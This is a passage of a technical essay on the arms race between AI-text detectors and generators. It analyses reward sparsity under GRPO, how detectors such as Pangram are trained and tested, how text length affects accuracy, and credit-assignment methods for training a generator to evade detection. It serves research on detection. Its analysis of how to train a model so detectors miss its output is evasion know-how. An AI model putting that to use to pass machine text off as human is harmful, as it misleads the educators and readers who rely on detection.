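### When nearly every output fails

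The toy model makes two assumptions that real text breaks. Its tells occur independently, and each one lowers the score by the same amount.

A real detector's score changes less in response to the same edit when it is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose that removing a stock phrase multiplies the odds that a draft is human-written by 1.65. A draft that scored 0.50 for human-likeness rises to 0.62, but a draft that scored 0.001 rises only to 0.00165. A detector that reports two decimals returns 0.00 both before and after that second edit.

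If the detector returns only pass or fail, every failing text gets the same score, however close it came to passing. If 1% of a generator's outputs pass, the chance that a group of eight contains no pass is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. All eight rewards are then zero, and GRPO's advantage formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

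A group in which every output passes is equally uninformative. For a pass rate $p$ and a group of $G$ independent outputs, the probability that the rewards don't vary is

$$(1-p)^G+p^G$$

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to find the pass rate below which most groups provide no gradient, which is about 8% for groups of eight. Larger groups help, but at a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 outputs for an even chance of at least one pass.

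Groups without variation in reward are common in mathematics training, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run with groups of eight in which 58.77% of 16,882 training steps had no variation. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining* describes a run in which it peaked at 85%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that models perform worse at times when they fail every attempt on a larger share of problems. This correlation doesn't prove that the missing gradient causes the worse performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

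More sampling doesn't always solve the problem. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, had two models attempt 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times each. The smaller model never solved 34% of them and the larger never solved 26%. (The authors have since attached a notice to the preprint saying that it contains an issue they are investigating and that results may change.)

When all the outputs in a group get the same score, only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the update, so these groups pull the generator back towards the patterns that originally gave its text away.

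When only one output in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whatever the reason it passed. If passes are rare, the output may have passed because of an accident of subject matter, such as an unusual place name that confused the detector, and the generator will need many more passes before the effects of such accidents average out.

Numeric scores avoid much of this, because they still rank eight drafts that all fail. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that the useful information in a reward can't exceed its entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable it is. For a verdict, this limit is one bit per output at a pass rate of 50%, its maximum, and 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. For an exact count of the tells in the toy model with 100 positions, it is about 4.4 bits, more than 50 times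 the limit for a verdict at the 1% pass rate.

A numeric score has less of an advantage over a verdict if the detector rounds its scores or if random variation is larger than the differences between them. In either case, a numeric score from a very confident detector may be little better than a verdict.

### When removing one tell changes nothing

Tells can also hide each other. Suppose a detector passes a text only if it has neither a formulaic outline nor a set of stock phrases, and the generator avoids each of these in 1% of its outputs. If the two are independent, one output in 10,000 passes. Abandoning the outline makes no difference in the other 99% of cases, in which the stock phrases are still there. The average gradient against the outline is

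$$-p_A(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the outline and $p_B$ that of the stock phrases. With $p_B=0.99$, the last factor cuts the gradient to a hundredth of what it would be if the stock phrases were gone. The same holds the other way round, so each tell blocks learning about the other.

The problem grows quickly with the number of tells. If a text passes only when it contains none of ten independent tells, and each tell appears in half of all outputs, one output in 1,024 passes.

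Some interactions between features make the generator's task easier. If the detector flags a text only when the outline and the stock phrases appear together, removing either is enough to pass. Training may assign credit to the wrong one, but this does no harm because the text passes anyway.

Mathematics training offers a close parallel to the case in which every tell must be removed. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links simple word problems into chains, so that each answer becomes an input to the next problem, and rewards only a correct final answer. In the paper's simplified model, the informative part of the gradient depends on the share of attempts that get every step right. This share shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially. If training starts with short chains and lengthens them only after the model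 has mastered the current length, the number needed per update grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

The experiments agree with the theory. A small model solved 3.57% of five-step chains before training, but only 1.49% after training on five-step chains alone. Mixing chains of all five lengths from the start did not work either. With the same amount of compute as the five-step training, training on chains of one step, then two, and so on up to five raised the score from 3.57% to 9.82%.

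The same experiments show that assuming independent errors can be misleading. The model solved 83% of single problems, so with independent errors it would have solved 69% of two-step chains, but it solved only 35%. Keeping track of an intermediate result was evidently an additional skill, much as keeping a narrator's voice consistent over several pages takes more than writing a series of good sentences.

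An evading generator can also start with easier tasks, such as prompts on which some outputs already pass, or a less demanding detector. GRPO does part of this selection automatically, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) observes, because a prompt contributes a gradient only when some of its outputs pass and others fail. But GRPO still uses computation on the other prompts, and it gets no gradient if no prompt has mixed results.

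Documents are harder to arrange this way than chains of problems. Solving a five-step chain requires solving its first two steps, but a paragraph that passes the detector alone may still belong to an essay whose structure shows that it was generated. Training on short passages could remove the signs of generated text within each passage but leave those in the structure of the whole document.

### How far the toy model holds for language models

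Most of the direct evidence comes from mathematics, where a program checks the answer. The comparison with detection is imperfect, but training follows the same rule in both cases and has the same problem of spreading one reward over many tokens.

Policy-gradient training provides about one bit of information per output, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines. In supervised learning, where the model predicts each token of a given text, the amount is proportional to the number of tokens. One of the company's policy-gradient experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. It trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Training the smallest adapter, which had about 3 million weights, worked as well as training the whole model.

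Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, which adjust a language model through fixed random directions in its weights. With one right-or-wrong reward per answer, accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of equally few numbers reached 83%. Their explanation, which matches the case of the shared habit, is that features that affect the reward keep appearing with it, so their effects add up over repeated samples, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel.

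Such results probably depend on what the model could already do. Morris and colleagues mention that their models' original training data may have included similar problems. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) adds that the 13-number result came from a model already tuned to follow instructions. With base models, using GRPO to train small sets of randomly placed weights failed, and the choice of which weights to train became important. A text generator has also been trained on an enormous amount of human prose, so it may need only a small adjustment to use a plainer or less regular style. It is less clear that a small adjustment could teach it to plan a document as a person would.

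*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative commentary, offers a broader explanation of how models can learn from so few bits. A reward provides very few bits, but all of them concern the task, while most of the many bits in supervised learning concern details that don't affect success. This would explain why models sometimes improve markedly within ten training steps. On this account, reinforcement learning can reach only behaviour that is a few bits away from what the model already does, and the model must already succeed reasonably often when training starts.

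Length alone has not stopped this kind of training. According to Zhang, a typical answer to an easy mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long, and one to a hard competition problem is 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Zhang considers giving every token the same advantage crude but workable for the shorter outputs. A 700-token essay is near the bottom of that range. If every token were a separate decision, as in the first toy model, a 23,000-token solution would need about 23,000 attempts to reach a ratio of 1 at each position. Training on long solutions succeeds with far fewer attempts per problem, which is good evidence that models learn shared habits of reasoning rather than a separate lesson for each position.

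*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) ran an original model on mathematics problems and checked at each token whether a version trained by reinforcement learning would have chosen a different one. The trained version would have done so at only 1% to 4% of positions. GRPO had adjusted the probability of every token in every output, so most of those adjustments must have cancelled out, as the toy model predicts.

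The changes occurred where the original model's next-token probabilities had high entropy, 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The newly preferred token was almost always among that model's five most likely choices. This too fits the toy model, in which the gradient at a position is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$.

Akgül and colleagues then inserted the trained model's preferred tokens at the changed positions and recovered its full accuracy. This was expected, because both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every token on which they disagreed reproduced the trained model's answer. In a more informative test, they inserted the preferred tokens only where the original model's entropy was high. With these replacements, the original model matched the trained model's accuracy on one of four pairs, came close on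 another, and clearly improved on the other two.

A detector's score can reward only the alternatives that the generator tries, so the tells hardest to train away are likely to be the choices it makes almost automatically. If it never leaves an argument unfinished, no sampled essay will show that doing so scores better. This limit applies even though style may well involve more positions where the choice of token matters than mathematical reasoning does, since nearly every sentence offers a choice of words.

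## What the detector learns from, and why length helps it

A trained detector also gets one piece of feedback per document. Its training set labels each text "human" or "machine" but doesn't mark which sentences justify the label. For a 700-token essay, the label provides one bit, which is no more than a generator gets from a pass-or-fail verdict and less than it can get from a numeric score. The detector still learns more from each document because its label doesn't mix together the effects of hundreds of choices.

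### How one label reaches every token

Let $s(x)$ be the detector's raw score for a text $x$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability that a machine wrote it. Let $y$ be 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. The usual training loss then has the gradient

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=\bigl(\sigma(s(x))-y\bigr)\,\nabla_w s(x)$$

The gradient for each of the detector's weights is the detector's error on a text multiplied by the effect of that weight on the text's score. Backpropagation computes this effect exactly, through every token. The remaining noise in the gradient comes from the choice of training documents.

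The toy model of the previous section shows how much this matters. Each document again has $T$ positions with or without a tell, and at each position machine texts have the tell 60% of the time and human texts 40%. The detector has one weight per position and starts with all of them at zero, so it gives every document a probability of 1/2. If $x_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ when the tell is present and $-\tfrac12$ when it is absent, one document pushes weight $i$ by

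$$\bigl(y-\tfrac12\bigr)x_i=\pm\tfrac14$$

The average push is $(0.6-0.4)/4=0.05$ and its standard deviation is 0.245, so about 24 documents bring the signal-to-noise ratio to 1. The same 24 documents reach that ratio at every position at once, whether the length $T$ is 100 or 10,000. The generator needed about $T-1$ outputs because its reward was a sum over all positions.

Weak tells still take many documents to learn. If a tell appears in 52.5% of machine texts and 47.5% of human texts, the number needed rises to about 400. At a ratio of 1, about 16% of the weights move in the wrong direction, so a detector with many weights and few training documents learns plenty of coincidences.

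### Counting bits

Thinking Machines gives a more formal argument for the poverty of the generator's signal. A policy-gradient update multiplies two things: the direction that makes the sampled text more likely, and the advantage. The generator wrote the text itself, so the direction contains no news about what the detector rewards. Only the advantage does. If $G$ is the update, $R$ the unknown reward function and $A$ the advantage, then

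$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the update reveals about the reward function and $H$ is entropy. A score reported to two decimals is therefore worth at most 6.7 bits, however long the text.

A model that learns by predicting the next token gets a correction at every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that each correction can carry at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Thinking Machines puts the typical loss at about one bit per token. At that rate, a 700-token essay would provide about 700 bits, although much of that is detail useful only for memorising the essay.

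*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* compared supervised and reinforcement learning in 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. A model trained on the number itself needed the same number of episodes whatever the size of $N$, while one given only "right" or "wrong" as feedback needed more episodes as $N$ grew. This is the most favourable case for supervised learning, since the number is all the model has to learn.

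The per-token figure applies to models that predict tokens, such as a generator trained to imitate human text. It doesn't apply to a detector, even though detectors learn by supervised learning, because a detector predicts only one label per text. Counted by labels, a detector gets no more feedback per text than a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

The generator's limit doesn't apply to the detector either. That limit depends on the sampled text containing nothing new, but the detector also gets new information from examples written by people. From one essay labelled "human", it can learn that people write "anyhow" or abandon an argument halfway. It's hard to say how many bits a detector gains this way, since a classifier needs to keep only what separates the two classes.

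Thinking Machines also warns that the limit may hold only for policy-gradient algorithms. A method that used the same scores to build a model of the detector could extract more information from each one.

### Human examples and their price

The human half of a detector's training set already contains choices that a generator never makes, such as leaving an argument unfinished, so the detector doesn't have to explore to find them.

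The detector's labels are also cheap. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, which could be labeled human by date alone. Each machine-written text takes one or two prompts to produce. Someone training a generator has to produce new text for every update and have it scored. According to Jabarian and Imas, commercial detectors charged an average of 2.3 to 5.7 cents per passage in 2025. At those prices, scoring the 70,000 outputs required in the toy model for a habit found in one essay out of a hundred would cost about $1,600 to $4,000. A company can afford that, and open detectors are free, so price is the least important of the detector's advantages.

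The detector's main limitation is that its machine examples come from generators that already exist. An exact gradient doesn't help it recognize a style that is missing from its training set. Emi and Spero tested their classifier on seven open models not used in its training. It caught more than 99.6% of each model's texts at a false positive rate of 1%, but none of those models had been trained to evade detection. A detector's maker must first obtain output from an evasive model before training the detector to catch it.

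### Matched pairs and hard examples

Pangram's mirrors, machine texts that match human documents in topic and length, stop a classifier from telling human from machine text by topic. For some mirrors, the language model continues the human document's opening sentences, which pulls its style towards the original. Emi and Spero also remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the classifier would rely almost entirely on them.

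Even so, accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of writing, and still did not pass 98% with a million examples in total. In *How does Pangram work?*, the company's plain-language account, Aerts (2026) calls 98% easy to reach and "egregiously bad", since it means one wrong answer in every 50 documents.

The gradient formula explains the plateau. A human text to which the detector gives a machine probability of 0.001 contributes a thousandth of the maximum gradient. Once the detector classifies most texts correctly and with confidence, it learns almost nothing from most batches. The generator has a similar problem when every output in a group fails, but the detector's developer can do more about it because difficult examples already exist among old documents.

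Emi and Spero call their remedy hard negative mining. They train a first classifier on 360,000 examples, run it over the large pool of human documents, and collect the false positives, up to 10,000 for each type of writing. Language models then write a mirror of each one. Emi and Spero add the human texts and their mirrors to the training set and retrain, repeating the cycle until the classifier stops improving. The mirrors matter here too, because if only the difficult human texts were added, the classifier could learn that anything on those subjects is human.

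The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on about 4 million held-out human documents, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. It also fell from 6.6% to below 1% on emails, which were absent from the training set, so the classifier had done more than memorize exceptions.

The same search works on machine-written texts. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) searched a public training set for the machine texts their classifier got most badly wrong, then retrained it on those texts and their human counterparts.

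Pangram 4, released in July 2026, still learns from manufactured pairs. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), a language model reads a human text and writes a new one on the same topic. It also edits parts of the original so that the detector can learn to recognise mixed authorship. The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures can't all describe one test, because the two error rates alone imply an AUROC of at least 0.996. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the slightly later Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the human documents and missed 3.3% of the fully machine-written ones, about ten times the miss rate the company reported for Pangram 4.

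### When one tell is enough

A detector can identify generated text from a single feature if people almost never produce that feature, so a generator has to remove every such feature to avoid detection. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the feature can occur in at most one human document out of 10,000, and few features of ordinary prose are that rare.

The word "delve" is a well-known sign of machine writing, but a single use is not enough to identify it. Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, reports that "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in machine text as in human text. If 5% of documents are machine-written, the probability that a document containing one "delve" is one of them is about 44%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to more than 99%.

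Masrour gives two short passages about wanting to read *The Great Gatsby*, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, both containing "delve". Pangram classified both correctly, but it could not have done so from the few words around "delve", which are nearly the same in each. Pangram therefore requires at least 50 words.

A detector usually gets its advantage by adding up many weak signs that a text is machine-generated. A generator that removes half of these signs still leaves evidence, and a longer text contains more of it.

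### How evidence adds up

Suppose a detector gives each token a number, and that the average for machine text is higher than the average for human text by $\delta$ standard deviations. For $n$ independent tokens, the difference between the two totals grows in proportion to $n$, but the random spread grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The totals are therefore $\delta\sqrt n$ standard deviations apart. With bell-shaped totals,

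$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of $\delta=0.05$ is invisible in any single token, but it gives these results:

| Tokens | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 3% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 99.6% | 90% |

At 1,000 tokens the AUROC looks respectable, yet at a strict threshold the detector catches almost nothing. To catch a share $\beta$ of machine texts at a false positive rate $\alpha$, it needs

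$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2$$

tokens, where $z_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. Catching 90% at a false positive rate of 1% takes about 5,200 tokens. Because $\delta$ is squared, a generator that halves the difference per token forces the detector to read four times as much.

Assuming that tokens are independent overstates how much length helps. Some people write a little like a chatbot throughout, which shifts all their tokens in the same direction, and more text from the same essay doesn't show that the shift comes from the writer's own style. If any two tokens in a document have a correlation of only 0.001, the separation can never exceed $\delta/\sqrt{0.001}$, or 1.58 standard deviations, so the AUROC levels off at 0.87 however long the document is.

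The source of the difference $\delta$ matters as much as its size, because length protects the detector only when $\delta$ is the sum of hundreds of unrelated habits. The detector's evidence then grows with length, but so does the noise in the generator's training signal for each choice. If $\delta$ instead comes from one habit repeated at every token, the evidence grows with length just as much, but so does the habit's effect on the score. Training can then remove the habit, and all the evidence with it, using only a handful of outputs.

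### Two theorems about the best possible detector

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection must become harder as language models improve. Their theorem uses the total variation distance between machine text and human text, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. "Texts that this detector flags" is one such set, so the share of machine text that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most $\mathrm{TV}$. Adding up this limit over all false positive rates gives

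$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1% requires at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues also estimated the distance for a series of language models and found that it shrank as the models became more advanced.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the distance between human and AI text depends on how much text there is. If single sentences from the two sources are any distance $\delta>0$ apart, the distance between collections of $n$ independent sentences approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, so enough text makes detection possible.

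A simple count shows why. By the definition of total variation, some yes-or-no property of a sentence is $\delta$ more common in one source than in the other. Count the sentences that have it and put the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's, then limits each kind of error to

$$e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

For $\delta=0.5$, 37 sentences are enough to bring both errors below 1%. For $\delta=0.1$ this method needs about 920 sentences, and a 500-word essay has perhaps 25. A university would have to pool about 37 essays from one student to reach that number, and pooling would work only if the student had written all of them or none.

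The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues derive a limit on a detector's performance for a given amount of text, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how that limit rises with more text. The result from Chakraborty and colleagues is weaker for a single document than for a collection, because sentences in one essay are not independent. They also have a version for dependent samples, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023).

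Little follows from either theorem about how a generator will fare against an actual detector. The best possible detector flags a text when the machine was more likely to write it than a person was, but nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given essay. Trained detectors approximate this rule from examples, and a generator can exploit their errors without coming any closer to human writing. Nicks and colleagues' generator, for example, evaded GPTZero with gibberish whose total variation distance from human text was probably close to 1.

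### Accuracy measured at different lengths

Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on types of writing that differ greatly in length. The table shows their AUROC figures, averaged over the four language models that produced the machine texts.

| Type of text | Average words | GPTZero | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 0.72 |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.59 |
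| Blogs | 199 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.57 |
| News | 460 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.43 |
| Résumés | 790 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.44 |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.62 |

GPTZero improves with length almost throughout, and Pangram has hardly any room to improve. The old RoBERTa classifier does best on the shortest texts. On news and résumés it ranks human text as more machine-like than machine text, so more tokens only add misleading evidence. Genre varies along with length in this table, so we can't attribute all of these differences to length.

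Pangram and GPTZero did worse on passages of under 50 words, although RoBERTa wrongly flagged fewer human texts of that length. Pangram's false positive rate was 1.9% on Amazon reviews this short, compared with 0.5% on all Amazon reviews, and GPTZero's average miss rate rose from 3.3% to 8.2%. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the short passages. GPTZero's worst result was missing 44% of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but that is probably four passages out of nine, since all the miss rates for that group are multiples of one ninth.

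Cutting the same texts to different lengths prevents genre from confounding the comparison. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) did this with texts from three benchmarks, and its own statistical detector reached an average AUROC of 0.815 at 64 tokens, 0.903 at 128 and 0.951 at 256. Given the figure at 64 tokens, the square-root rule predicts 0.897 at 128 and 0.963 at 256. The first doubling therefore helped about as much as it would if tokens were independent, and the second helped less, as expected if tokens partly repeat each other's evidence. Between 64 and 256 tokens, the share of machine text caught at a 5% false positive rate rose from 40% to 80%.

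*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays of about 300 words in steps down to 50, cutting only at the ends of sentences, and every detector got worse. Ghostbuster, a classifier based on token probabilities, got much worse below 250 words, while a RoBERTa classifier declined the least. Similarly, *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the human texts one system wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it cleared averaged 421.

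A second problem with short texts is that an average over few tokens varies more, so short human texts cross a fixed threshold more often than long ones. A threshold that gives 5% false positives at 200 tokens would give about 36% at 10 tokens if the tokens were independent. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured 29% for Binoculars in this situation. For a detector based on plain log-likelihood, the rate fell to about 1%, possibly because the first tokens of any passage are hard to predict and so look human. They recommend a separate threshold for each range of lengths, and no verdict where the detector can't be informative.

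Some kinds of writing give a detector little evidence at any length. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* advises against screening bullet lists, templates and single-sentence answers, which leave little room for a language model's style to appear. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the detector had a false positive rate of 0.49% on poetry, compared with 0.04% or less on most other kinds of writing.

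### Detectors that read in windows

A detector benefits fully from length only if it combines evidence from the whole document. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which used Pangram on analysts' reports, describes the detector as moving a sliding window over documents of more than 400 words, classifying each window, and then combining the results.

How much this loses depends on how the detector combines the windows. The 10,000-token document from the earlier table, with $\delta=0.05$, divides into 20 windows of 500 tokens. Adding up the raw scores of all the windows loses nothing, and the detector still catches 99.6% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. If the detector first reduces each window's score to a yes-or-no vote and then counts the votes, it catches about 95%. If one flagged window is enough to flag the document, each window needs a much stricter threshold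 to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and the detector catches only about 26%. That last rule makes more sense for documents in which a machine wrote one passage and a person wrote the rest.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words as entirely machine-written and the 5,000-word essay containing it as entirely human, both with high confidence. deBoer claims to have written the essay without a language model, and when he divided the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those as human too. Within the essay, the section probably shared its windows with neighbouring text that changed the result. This is one case, and it came to light only because a reader made an accusation, so we can infer little from it about how often such contradictions occur.

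Detectors also make the opposite error. Masrour and colleagues report that the version before Pangram 3.3 sometimes labeled the later segments of long machine-written documents as human, and that Pangram 3.3 does so less often.

A window of a few hundred words is also too short to show how a long document is organized. If every section of a report has the same structure, or the ending repeats the opening point by point, a detector can use that pattern only if its final step compares windows. Such features are among the hardest for a generator to unlearn from a single score, so a detector that ignores them loses some of its best evidence. A detector that publishes its segment scores gives a generator's trainer a separate score for each passage.

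## Ways to tell the generator where it went wrong

Scoring passages separately gives a generator more detail than one score for the whole text. A trainer can also complete a partial text many times and compare the results, or train a second network to predict the final score. With access to the detector's weights, the trainer can compute how each token affects that score. All these methods try to estimate a token's credit, the difference it makes to the average final score.

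### Finishing the same text many times

The most direct method is to stop after a given token, have the generator finish the text several times, and average the detector's scores. Yu and colleagues did this at every position in SeqGAN. With $N$ completions, the estimated value of the first $t$ tokens is

$$\hat Q(y_1,\dots,y_t)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\bigl(y^{(n)}\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the human-likeness score and each $y^{(n)}$ starts with the same $t$ tokens but has its own ending. If essays that start "My grandmother kept" average 0.40 and those that start "My grandmother kept bees" average 0.46, the word "bees" earns a credit of 0.06. (SeqGAN uses the averages themselves as rewards, without subtracting the previous one.)

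Comparing completions from the same starting point requires only the detector's scores, and Zhang shows that it gives an unbiased estimate of credit. A trained network's predictions are only a proxy for credit until someone checks them against such completions.

The drawback is the amount of scoring and generation required. For a 500-token text with 16 completions at each position, the detector has to score 499 × 16 + 1 = 7,985 texts, since the finished text needs only one score. The generator also has to write about 2 million tokens of endings to evaluate 500 tokens. At the prices Jabarian and Imas found for commercial detectors, the scores for one essay would cost roughly $180 to $460.

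Even then, the estimates for early tokens are poor. In the toy model of independent tells, one choice changes the number of tells by 1. After the first of 500 tokens, the number of tells in the possible endings has a standard deviation of about 11, so the average over 16 endings still has a standard deviation of about 2.8. With ten tokens left, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.4.

In that model, a trainer would do better to use the 8,000 calls to score 8,000 new texts. The signal-to-noise ratio would then be about 4 at every position. Scoring completions of a single text gives a ratio of about 0.25 in the middle of the text, even with a perfect baseline. A new text's score contains some information about all 500 choices, whereas SeqGAN uses each completion's score to evaluate only one.

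Generating completions is more worthwhile when a few choices matter far more than the rest and the trainer knows where they are. *ProbePO* (2026) generates completions at only a few chosen points in solutions to mathematics problems. In one example, two such points divide the solution into three segments. Eight completions at each point require only 16 extra texts, and they gave the segments advantages of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. With 32 completions per point, the advantages were +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53, so eight completions gave the right signs but made the penalty for the middle segment about four times too large.

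Another limitation is that the value of an opening depends on how the current generator continues it, so a digressive opening earns no credit as long as the generator still follows it with a standard five-paragraph essay.

Completions don't help if they all fail. When Yu and colleagues cut short the generator's initial training on real examples, the opposing network confidently rejected nearly everything the generator wrote. Almost every token then received the same low reward, and the generator improved slowly and erratically. Most of their tests used sequences of only 20 or 32 tokens.

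### Predicting the final score

A critic, such as the second network in PPO, is a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished text. It replaces all the completions at a given position with one prediction.

In *MaskGAN*, Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) trained a generator to fill in blanks in existing text. Their critic was an extra output on the network that scored the generator's words, and shared all that network's other weights. Adding the critic reduced the variance of the gradient estimates by an order of magnitude. The earlier versions had no critic and perhaps no baseline, so using a simple average as the baseline might have achieved part of this reduction. They evaluated samples of only 20 or 40 words.

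Critics later fell out of favour for large language models because they required a lot of computing resources and were unreliable. To find out why, Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would solve a mathematics problem from a partial solution. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the results varied sharply between random starting points. They attribute this partly to the critic having to answer in a single pass, even though working out whether a partial solution will succeed can take many steps of computation.

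Their own critic reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the generator's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. Given eight possible next segments, this critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Each training step used about 2.1 times the computing resources of a standard PPO step. Final accuracy averaged 51.9% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO.

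That is a small gain for twice the computation, and Shan and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. A critic for evasion would have to predict how the generator will finish a text and how the detector will score it. This may be easier than predicting whether a proof will work out, because style tends to stay the same from one paragraph to the next. But a handful of ordinary scores can be enough for the generator to unlearn habits that run through a whole text, so the critic would add the least where its predictions are most accurate.

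The critic also has to adapt to changes in the generator during training, and to any updates the developer makes to the detector in that time. GPT-5, a strong general model, had a mean squared error of 0.129 as a critic, compared with 0.051 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task.

Using predictions only as a baseline does not change the goal of training. As Shan and colleagues point out, the generator's reward still comes from the final score, so it gains nothing by producing text that the critic overrates. Separate rewards for each step don't provide this protection.

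### Scoring tokens, sentences and passages

In ScratchGAN, a system from de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, the network that opposes the generator reads a text one word at a time. After each word it estimates the probability $D$ that the text so far comes from a real document. The reward for that step is

$$r_t=2D(y_1,\dots,y_t)-1$$

which runs from −1 to +1. Each word's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later ones, with distant rewards counting for less. A single pass over a 500-token text produces 500 scores, whereas completions would take 8,000 calls. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues wanted frequent rewards because an untrained generator's sentences are so obviously fake that a single score at the end would teach it nothing.

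Even with frequent rewards, ScratchGAN still needed to average over many texts. When its features were added one at a time, the largest improvement came from using more texts per update, which reduces noise. The texts were single sentences of no more than 100 words.

A score for an unfinished text can mislead when the sign of AI writing is visible only in the text as a whole. Suppose essay A is lively for three paragraphs, but its last paragraph restates each point of the first, while essay B starts unremarkably and ends well. The table shows the score after each paragraph and the sum of the rewards from ScratchGAN's formula, leaving out the discount for later rewards.

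| Essay | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Training on the sum would favour essay A, even though the finished essay would almost certainly fail. Rewarding each paragraph for the change in the score corrects this, because the changes add up to the final score minus the starting one. Starting from 0.5, A earns −0.4 in total and B earns +0.4. But A's whole loss occurs in the last paragraph, and the scores don't show whether the opening, the ending or only the combination caused it.

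Fedus and colleagues found that their scoring network could not identify which word was wrong in "the director director guided the series". Either "director" could be the mistake, since "the associate director guided" and "the director expertly guided" are both natural, and the network gave both words the same probability. They fixed this by giving the network the original text around the blanks that the generator had filled. When a generator writes a whole essay, there is no original text for the network to use as a comparison.

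Scoring every possible next word, which Fedus and colleagues also considered, would show directly how the alternatives compare, but the computation required grows with the vocabulary. Even the small news vocabulary in the ScratchGAN experiments had 5,700 words, so each position would need 5,700 scores.

Another approach scores different kinds of fault separately. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, used one network to score how well the sentences of a paragraph belong together and another to score how well each sentence follows the one before. After "Once you get there you are greeted by the staff", the second network should give a higher score to "They explain everything to you" than to "You explain everything to them".

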